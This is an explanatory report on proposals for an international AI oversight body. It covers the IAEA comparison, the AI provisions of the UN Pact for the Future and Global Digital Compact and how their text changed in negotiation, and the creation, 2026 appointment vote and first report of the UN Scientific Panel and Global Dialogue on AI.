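# An international body to oversee AI: the UN Pact for the Future and the nuclear comparison

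## What an international body for AI is, and how states create one

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation, panel or standing forum through which states jointly address some of AI's risks or benefits. Several exist. The United Nations has a 40-member Scientific Panel on AI and a recurring forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, maintains AI principles. In July 2026 China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. No group of states has yet created an oversight agency, meaning an intergovernmental body with the power to check whether states or companies follow agreed AI rules.

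Advocates of such an agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. States founded the IAEA in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and its inspectors work inside nuclear facilities, under agreements with the states concerned, to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Governments addressed AI at the UN in the Pact for the Future, a political declaration that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The Pact led to the panel and the forum, but not to an inspecting agency. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, in the last weeks of his term as UN Secretary-General, called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models,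 according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A testing laboratory, a rule-making council and an inspectorate are very different institutions, but each could provide part of this framework.

### Seven functions

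International organisations do seven kinds of work that matter here. The examples in the table come from outside AI.

| Function | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Reviews research and reports what experts agree on | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Convening governments | Gives states a regular place to compare policies or negotiate | The yearly UN climate conferences |
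| Setting standards | Writes common technical or safety rules | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Verifying compliance | Gathers evidence on whether parties keep the rules | IAEA inspectors, who account for nuclear material |
| Enforcing | Imposes a cost on a party that breaks the rules | The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iran from 2006 |
| Sharing benefits | Helps poorer countries obtain a technology | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to low-income countries |
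| Running joint research | Pools money and staff in one programme | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

Other lists divide the functions of such a body slightly differently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight, including the control of inputs such as chips and data. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that Guterres convened in 2023, named seven in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), ranging from regular assessment of where AI is heading to compliance and accountability.

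The functions are worth distinguishing because achieving one does not guarantee the next. A scientific panel can establish that a kind of model is dangerous without any state agreeing to a limit. States can agree to a limit but refuse to let anyone check whether they comply. An inspectorate can find a breach but have no means of punishing it. The IAEA is roughly in this position, since it can do little more than report a breach to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom each hold a veto.

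### What people mean by "an agency"

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted an international organisation for AI like CERN, while Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, favoured one like the IAEA. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the UN*, pointed out that the two would differ fundamentally in function and design. A CERN for AI would do its own research, whereas an IAEA for AI would inspect research done by others.

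Ho and colleagues sorted the options into four model institutions, each with its own weak point:

- A commission on the pattern of the IPCC would build expert consensus, but it would have little research on advanced AI to draw on and would have to resist politicisation.
- A governance organisation, closer to ICAO or the IAEA, would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Its standards might not keep up with the technology, and states would need a reason to join.
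- A collaborative like Gavi would spread access to advanced systems, including systems with dangerous uses.
- A joint safety project like CERN would need access to companies' models, and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

People who want an AI body modelled on the IAEA disagree about what it should do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In these works, proponents of an "IAEA for AI" variously wanted it to promote safe use, set standards, conduct technical research, apply safeguards or help states cooperate. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, also invokes the IAEA, but much of his case is about testing models before release. Britain and the United States already have institutes that do this, and he asks why the other 191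 UN members should not have the same assurance. A shared testing service could provide it without any power to inspect.

Governments also differ on what such a body should do. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, proposed that UN members explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. These functions cover three rows of the table. WAICO has different priorities. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists capacity building, matching supply and demand for AI, and supporting the UN's role. A list from RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states,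 adds harmonising technical standards, but neither list includes inspection.

### Frontier AI, training compute and verification

Most proposals for oversight concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system leaves the frontier once better ones overtake it. Hatz uses a second definition, from earlier work on regulation, in which frontier AI means highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. An agency using the first definition would follow a handful of leading developers, while under the second its task would grow every year, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears.

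Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for a language model multiplies six by the number of the model's adjustable parameters and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, however. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many developers will later be able to afford training that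 only a few can afford now.

Verification means using evidence, rather than trust, to check that a party does what it agreed to do. It differs from evaluation, which means testing a model to find out what it can do. Suppose states agreed that no company would train a model above a certain amount of compute without an outside safety test. The test would be an evaluation, while verification would have to establish, among other things, that nobody had trained such a model in secret. To do that, inspectors would need evidence about chips and data centres as well as the models companies had declared. Hatz found that verification is a dominant theme in the literature, which lists many obstacles: AI is software, it changes fast, its workings are opaque, and the same system can serve civilian and military ends. Several of the works therefore turn to hardware, because chips are physical objects that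 come from few suppliers.

### Why so few companies, in two countries

Training a frontier model takes large amounts of data, computing power and skilled staff. The UN AI Advisory Body observed in 2023 that only well-resourced states and large technology companies could obtain all three, and that the specialised chips needed were in short supply worldwide. By then, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had further limited access by restricting sales to China of certain AI chips and of the machines that make them.

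Three years later, the group is still small. Diario de Pernambuco describes a race that Washington and Beijing dominate. allAfrica reported that Guterres, at the Barbados summit where he made his call, said two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to weaponise AI. He was speaking only of weapons, not of frontier AI in general. He also said power was moving from states to a few companies and people.

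That second claim needs qualifying, because the governments that host these companies can overrule them. Accascina recounts a case from mid-2026 in which a US export-control suspension took the most capable model of Anthropic, an American AI company, offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Department of Commerce authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and users elsewhere had no part in them. The case suggests that host governments hold the power to admit an oversight agency's inspectors. If the United States and China joined, the agency could reach most frontier developers through two national legal systems, but it would miss much of what it was meant to watch if either country stayed out.

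### Four legal routes

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI instruments, points out that most international law addresses the governments that sign it, not private actors such as technology companies. So however states create an international AI body, a laboratory's duties will ordinarily come from the law of the country where it operates.

The quickest way for states to create an international body for AI is through a resolution of the UN General Assembly. Article 22 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to set up subsidiary organs by vote, with no ratification and no veto. A resolution of 26 August 2025 established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records. The Assembly can instruct its own organs and decide the UN's budget, but it can only recommend how states should act, so a body it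 created could not oblige a government to open a data centre to inspectors. Funding comes from voluntary donations or from the UN's regular budget. Every member contributes to that budget on a fixed scale, and the United States and China contribute the most.

A treaty organisation has firmer powers but takes longer to build. States negotiate a founding treaty, which binds only those that join. The treaty can provide for a governing council, a staff, a budget that members fund through assessed contributions, and rights of inspection. The IAEA was created this way, and WAICO is a current example. Its 29 founders signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), and SESEC counted 37 members soon afterwards. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found in *World Artificial Intelligence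 Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that it was still undefined who would pay and who would make decisions. The agreement assigns decisions to a Council of members.

A binding treaty can still lack rules specific to the most advanced AI, however. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds states that ratify it, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. The same study found that it creates no obligation aimed specifically at general-purpose models, the category that includes all frontier systems.

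A UN specialized agency is a treaty organisation that has concluded an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. It has its own founding treaty, its own members, and its own budget, which the members pay into directly. ICAO and the World Health Organization are specialized agencies. The agreement provides for coordination with the rest of the UN system but gives the agency no authority over states that have not joined it. The IAEA is an autonomous organisation rather than a specialized agency, though it reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council.

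The last route is a coalition outside the UN, which a few states can start without waiting for the rest. It can be based on a treaty or only on a political understanding. For example, the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, in 1989 without a treaty. Members bind only themselves and share the costs as they agree, but they can pressure outsiders by withholding goods or closing markets. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed making market access conditional on accepting a set of AI security principles.

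The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more demanding version. It would create a coalition with a technical body to track chips and verify their use, and the members of an Executive Council would fund the regular budget. WAICO also somewhat resembles a coalition because it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although any state may join. Its 37 members do not include the United States, and the 22 signatories of the September proposal include neither the United States nor China.

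A state that stays out of a treaty organisation or coalition has no obligations to it. The Security Council is the exception, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. The United States and China can each veto those decisions.

### A crowded field with a gap in it

States have used several of these routes for AI at once. Scholars call the result a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Guey and colleagues compared fifteen AI instruments and bodies by whom they admit, how they are organised and what they emphasise. The Western-led ones tend to select members by shared values or capability and to concentrate on rights and safety. The UN's are open to all and combine development with human rights. WAICO's proposed design combined open membership with an agenda of development and national sovereignty.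 The comparison is based on the researchers' reading of public documents, which for WAICO predate its agreement, so it is better evidence of declared aims than of conduct. Guey and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that fragmentation has disadvantages but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt.

The institutions concentrate on some functions and neglect others. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue brings countries together to discuss AI, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. On standards, the EU's AI Act has adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. To share AI's benefits, the UN supports a network of 27 training and research centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026),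 and participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

Ho and colleagues mapped international efforts in 2023 and found no institution that monitored compliance. Accascina wrote in July 2026 that there was still no multilateral body whose technical staff could examine a laboratory's work, and no multilateral arrangement for evaluating training runs. A copy of the IAEA would not necessarily fill this gap. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination warned in its *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) that lessons from monitoring aviation, shipping and nuclear energy must allow for the decentralised nature of AI systems. Inspectors also need an agreed rule to inspect against, and the world's governments have not agreed on one for frontier AI. The case for a new agency therefore depends on which function is missing today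 and whether an agency would supply it.

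## What the Pact for the Future says about AI

In May 2023, OpenAI argued that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of advanced AI systems, check whether developers met safety standards and track their use of computing power. TRT World reported that on 12 June UN Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists he "would be favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He called the model very interesting, but added that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat he leads. A Secretary-General can propose an inspectorate and appoint experts to study one, but cannot require any country to admit inspectors.

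Five weeks later, on 18 July 2023, the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. Guterres briefed the members, as did Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This time Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and offered three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC. These bodies do very different work, so he was no longer backing one particular function. Russia's representative argued that the subject belonged in specialised forums, and the Council took no decision.

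### The High-level Advisory Body

In June Guterres had also promised a group of experts to advise on AI governance. This became the UN AI Advisory Body, formally the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which he convened for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The Star's *Details of 7 recommendations by UN advisory body to govern artificial intelligence* (2024) describes them as a mix of technology executives, officials from governments such as Spain and Saudi Arabia, and academics from countries including the United States, Russia and Japan. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind their employers or governments.

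The final report came out on 19 September 2024 under the same title as the interim one, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It represents a majority consensus, and the UN AI Advisory Body did not expect any member to endorse every point. In a passage that GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* quotes, the members argued that neither markets nor a "fragmented patchwork" of separate national and international efforts would be enough. They made seven recommendations:

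- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance
- an AI standards exchange, to bring together the organisations that write technical standards
- a capacity development network, to train people and officials in countries with little AI expertise
- a global fund for AI, to help those countries obtain computing power, models and data
- a global AI data framework, with common principles for governing the data that developers use
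- an AI office within the UN Secretariat, to coordinate the UN's own work

None of these is an inspecting agency. The UN AI Advisory Body discussed that idea separately, in a section headed "An international AI agency?". Its members wrote that states might need to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They set no threshold for either condition, so governments could disagree indefinitely about whether the risks justified such an institution. Concentration could matter because inspectors can watch a few large developers more easily than thousands of small ones.

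The final report appeared only three days before governments adopted the Pact, after they had negotiated the Pact's text for months. But negotiators had been able to read the interim report since December 2023, and governments agreed to measures similar to several of the recommendations.

### Existential risk in the opening paragraphs

The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) consists of a main declaration, which contains 56 numbered actions, and two annexes. The main declaration covers poverty, war, finance, science, young people and reform of the UN itself. Most of the provisions on AI are in the first annex, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that also covers internet access, online safety and data. The second annex is a declaration on future generations.

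The leaders wrote in paragraph 2 of the Pact that humanity faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Researchers generally use "existential" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and "catastrophic" for a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. The leaders defined neither term, and the paragraph does not name AI or any other specific danger. Science and technology first appear in paragraph 3, as a source of hope for a "breakthrough to a better and more sustainable future".

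The leaders were more specific about other dangers. They called climate change one of the greatest challenges of the time in paragraph 11 and said in paragraph 46 that a nuclear war would devastate all humankind. In paragraph 51, which introduces the Compact, they said that AI enables sustainable development and has huge potential, and that governments should manage its risks through cooperation.

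In paragraph 3 of the Compact, governments recognised that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This is the closest the Compact comes to the language of the Pact's paragraph 2. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in any of the Compact's fourteen paragraphs on AI governance. Citing the Pact as a UN finding that AI is an existential risk would therefore be a mistake, because it joins two passages that governments kept apart. Some governments have since made the connection themselves.

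Paragraph 82, on "complex global shocks", could also apply to a disaster involving AI. These shocks are events that severely disrupt a significant share of countries and of the world's population, across several sectors at once, so a large enough AI accident would fit the definition. But governments asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing authorities. He gains no new power to prevent such an event, though he can call states together after it happens.

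### Military AI

The Pact covers military AI separately, in paragraph 48, under Action 27 on new and emerging technologies. Governments decided to continue assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military applications of AI. They also asked the Secretary-General to keep reporting on new technologies that affect international security.

The same paragraph covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments agreed to advance discussions "with urgency" in an existing group of governmental experts. The aim is to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or a voluntary code. Guterres had asked for more in July 2023, when he urged the Security Council to support a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

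Governments used firmer language for biological weapons. In paragraph 47 of the Pact, they agreed to develop measures to strengthen the norms against them, "including possible legally binding measures". They had a 1970s convention prohibiting these weapons to build on, but no comparable agreement on AI.

The Compact does not fill the gap, because governments limited it to the "non-military domain" (paragraph 4). This boundary is hard to apply to frontier models, since an army and a hospital can use the same model. An inspector with a purely civilian mandate might be unable to enter a data centre once its owner declared the work inside to be military.

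### Objective 5 of the Global Digital Compact

The Compact's fifth objective, set out in paragraphs 50 to 63, is to enhance international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". Governments first called for a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach, with full and equal representation of all countries. In paragraph 51 they called for an urgent assessment of AI's impact, opportunities and risks for sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals. Paragraph 53 adds possible harm to employment and the environment. Neither paragraph lists loss of human control over an AI system, a central concern of many advocates of an oversight agency.

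Paragraph 55 sets four aims:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it
- to make different countries' approaches to governance compatible, by sharing good practice
- to help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI systems
- to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems

The last aim, human oversight, means that people supervise what an AI system does, not that an international body supervises the companies that build it. For example, a doctor might review an AI system's diagnosis before acting on it.

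Governments agreed to create new institutions only in paragraph 56. Under 56(a) they committed to establish, within the UN, a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" with balanced geographic representation. The panel is meant to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. It will draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks, so it reviews work that others have done. The paragraph gives the panel no right to demand a company's test results, examine a model or enter a building.

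In paragraph 56(b), governments committed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders", a UN phrase for companies, researchers, campaign groups and others with an interest. The Dialogue would take place alongside existing UN conferences. The paragraph does not give it any decisions to make.

Both provisions are brief because governments postponed the details. In paragraph 57 they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists consultations from January 2025 and drafts up to July, a month before the Assembly set up both bodies.

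### Capacity-building, money and companies

Four of the fourteen paragraphs concern poorer countries' access to AI. In paragraphs 60 to 62, governments encouraged partnerships to provide training, open models, data and computing power, and promised to support affordable computing resources and data sets that reflect local languages and cultures. These measures matter to the many states that have no frontier developer and little prospect of one. They could also make oversight harder, because anyone can download and adapt an open model, and an agency would struggle to keep track of every copy.

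Paragraph 63, on funding, commits no one to pay. Governments stressed the importance of more investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists. They asked the Secretary-General to take into account the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund when developing "innovative voluntary financing options", which the Assembly could consider later. Davies (2024), in *What is the UN's Global Digital Compact and what does it mean*, overstates this request by reporting that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund.

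In paragraph 32, governments called on technology companies to define their responsibilities and to commit to standards and "auditable public reports". In paragraph 36, they called on developers to keep working on ways to counter harm from AI-generated content, such as building safeguards into the training of models and labelling or watermarking their output. In paragraph 58, they called on the organisations that write technical standards to collaborate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. These are all appeals, and although an auditable report comes close to what a verification system would need, governments did not specify who would audit it or what would happen to a company that never published one.

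Only two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue, became commitments to create something specifically for AI. Governments adopted others in a looser form. They asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general (paragraph 48 of the Compact), rather than creating the data framework for AI that the experts wanted. They also asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate all of the UN's digital work (paragraph 72), instead of the AI office the experts wanted.

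### How the text changed in negotiation

Two earlier versions of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* show how far the AI provisions changed. Negotiations began with the zero draft in spring 2024, and the first revision followed in May.

| Provision | Zero draft | First revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's output | Reports every six months, and early warning where necessary | Reports, with no set frequency and no early warning | Assessments, with no set frequency |
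| The panel's technical work | Common assessment methods, definitions and classifications | The same, plus measures to reduce risk | None specified |
| The forum | Yearly dialogue of experts, some from government AI safety institutes | Yearly contact group of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance | Dialogue of governments and all relevant stakeholders, with no set frequency |
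| Money | Global fund, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | Global fund, with an initial $100 million | Request for voluntary financing options |
| The UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Vital" | "Important" |
| Review of the Compact | Every two years from the session that began in 2025 | One meeting, in the session that began in 2026 | One meeting, in the session that begins in 2027 |

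The early warning is probably the most significant loss for oversight, because it would have given the panel a reason to speak up between reports when a new model or an incident changed the situation. The loss of common assessment methods also matters, because results from different countries' testing institutes are hard to compare if each institute measures something different. Negotiators also replaced "scientific consensus", which was a goal in both drafts, with "scientific understanding". A panel that seeks consensus has to establish what experts agree on, which may make its conclusions harder for governments to dismiss, while one that promotes understanding can just set out competing views.

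The commitment to a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics weakened in the same way. The zero draft would have committed governments to adhere to the recommendation, the first revision called it voluntary, and in the adopted text governments only take it into account. References to safety standards and risk management also disappeared from the general aims, although the appeal to standards organisations still mentions safety.

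Not all of the changes weakened the text. The aim of promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, now paragraph 55(d), was added to the list of aims after the first revision. Some of the cuts only postponed a decision, because the talks under paragraph 57 gave governments another chance to set how often the panel would report. The drafts do not show which governments asked for which changes, so blaming the weaker wording on any one country or on the companies would be a guess.

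Neither draft contained an inspectorate, a licensing system or any other means of checking what developers do. An oversight agency was absent from the opening draft, so negotiators did not remove one from these texts. Guterres had welcomed the idea more than nine months before that draft.

### The adoption and Russia's amendment

On 22 September 2024, as the Assembly prepared to adopt the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN system shall not intervene in matters essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter already contains this principle. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* reported that some diplomats saw the opposition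 of Africa and Mexico as a blow to Moscow, which had made inroads in several African countries.

The UN General Assembly record shows that the Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, as resolution 79/1. The figure of 143 therefore counts the states that did not want to reopen a negotiated text at the last minute, not those that supported the Pact, let alone its provisions on AI. Many of them might well raise Russia's point themselves if someone proposed sending international inspectors into their data centres.

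Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on one. A government can let a resolution pass and still object to it, as Argentina did. Two days after the Pact's adoption, President Javier Milei told the Assembly that his country dissented from it.

### What a political declaration obliges states to do

The Pact and the Compact are not legally binding, as Davies noted. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can hold it responsible, but no parliament had to ratify the Pact. A government that ignores the Pact breaks a political promise and may damage its reputation, but no other state can take it to court based on the text alone.

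The Compact regulates no AI system or developer, and governments' obligation to form a scientific panel is political rather than legal. Some early coverage obscured this. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) described the Compact as the first truly worldwide agreement on the "international regulation" of AI and said governments were "obligated" to form the panel.

The force of each provision depends largely on whom it addresses. When governments "request" something of the Secretary-General or the President of the Assembly, it has practical effect because both work for the member states. When governments "commit" to something, they have to act themselves. The panel and the dialogue were comparatively easy commitments to keep, since states could set them up with another Assembly resolution and no country had to change its laws. When governments "call on" companies, nothing follows unless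 a company agrees or a national legislature acts. Companies may voluntarily endorse the Compact under paragraph 66. Governments also kept wide discretion in paragraph 64, which lets each implement the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities".

A declaration can still influence later negotiations. In a General Assembly debate on 7 October 2024, according to the UN record, one delegation called the Pact and the Compact a "clear political signal" on AI governance. It argued on that basis that the UN should have a leading role and that a small circle of countries should not monopolise the field. Diplomats use agreed texts in this way to claim that a question belongs in one forum rather than another. Opponents of an agency can also cite the same text, replying that governments considered AI at length in 2024 and chose a panel and a dialogue.

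### Which functions the Pact supplies

Of the seven functions of international bodies, the Pact's provisions on civilian AI cover those involving information and discussion well but none of those involving control.

| Function | What governments agreed | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | A scientific panel, in paragraph 56(a) | Yes |
| Convening governments | A global dialogue, in paragraph 56(b) | Yes |
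| Setting standards | An appeal to existing standards organisations, in paragraph 58 | Encouraged only |
| Verifying compliance | Nothing | No |
| Enforcing | Nothing | No |
| Sharing benefits | Partnerships and a search for voluntary funding, in paragraphs 60 to 63 | In part |
| Running joint research | Support for cooperation on data and computing power, but no common research programme | No |

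The Compact also lacks the agreed rules that inspectors would need. It sets no limit on how powerful a model may be, and it does not require models to be tested before release or large training runs to be reported.

The Compact provides one fixed occasion to raise the matter, a high-level review that governments will hold under paragraph 74 during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Secretary-General will give them a progress report for the review. The one-year deadline that Guterres proposed at Barbados for a framework on AI risk would expire two months into that session. Leaders will review the whole Pact under paragraph 17 at the start of the next session, in 2028.

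## The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), defines nearly everything that either body may do.

### Choosing the Panel's 40 members

The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and sends a list of 40 names to the Assembly, which appoints the members. Governments can nominate people, but no country is entitled to a seat. The Secretary-General must look for expertise in AI and related fields, a balance of regions and of men and women, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

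Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them while they serve. The resolution does not require members with a conflict to stand aside, and it does not require the disclosures to be public. This could matter because many of the people who know frontier AI best work or have worked for the companies that build it.

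The Panel's funding is also a weak point. The UN Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University, noted that the UN had allocated no new money from its regular budget to the Dialogue. Donations must at least be public. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, before the first members' terms end in February 2029, it may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

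### What the Panel may say

Each year the Panel presents one summary report at the Global Dialogue, and it can add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. Its co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. Negotiators dropped the idea of early warnings from the Compact in 2024. The briefs make up for this a little, because the Panel could publish one within weeks of an incident. But no company or government has to report incidents to the Panel, so it depends on what others choose to publish.

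The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula similar to that of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The Panel can report, for example, that developers set their own safety thresholds and that nobody outside checks them, but it cannot instruct governments to license developers. This restriction makes it easier for states with opposing policies to accept the same evidence, though it also leaves each government free to draw its own conclusions, including that it need not act.

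Panel members have already come close to prescribing policy. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. They were more careful about international institutions, writing that coordinated action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" but not who should coordinate it.

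The Assembly also carried over the Compact's limit to non-military matters, and negotiators tightened the wording late in the talks. The third revision from June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), states only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the adopted text, the activities of both bodies "are limited to" that domain. This may be why the first report refers repeatedly to misuse by "private actors".

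### How the Global Dialogue works

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. It has a plenary for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, a segment for senior government representatives, and thematic discussions. The Assembly listed seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source models, and the compatibility of national rules.

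The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting. The first meeting's co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary in their own name. Camelli and de Mooij call this a "non-negotiating format" because participants exchange views and do not draft commitments, so governments take on no new obligations by attending.

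The one exception is the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which governments will then take into the review of the Compact. Any proposal for stronger oversight could enter the UN's formal process at this point. Agreeing on priority areas is much less than accepting inspections, but states have no other UN negotiation on civilian AI scheduled before the review.

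### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026. The UN often makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a position. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The UN's record of the meeting shows that Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called for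 a vote on such a matter.

The United States objected to the Panel's existence, though the Assembly was formally voting only on its members. It had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier. Its opposition could not stop the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel in their personal capacity, alongside two members from China. The vote is still a poor sign for an oversight agency, because the country with the most frontier developers opposed even a scientific panel, which requires very little of governments.

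### The first assessment

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven domains, from AI science and economics to security, human rights and child safety. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The Mila institute in Montreal, which Bengio founded, said the co-chairs regarded the preliminary version as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of countries where companies develop AI.

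The members reviewed published research and data but did not run experiments or test models themselves. The text expresses a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Governments did not approve it line by line, so the scientists decided the wording, but no state has accepted the findings.

The Panel found that AI capabilities were improving fast, and possibly at an accelerating rate. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The Panel also cited research showing that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Members advised caution about such scores because a model may have memorised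 the answers during training, and because a test can no longer show which models are better once most score near 100%.

Control over AI is concentrated. According to the United Nations report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. The members wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

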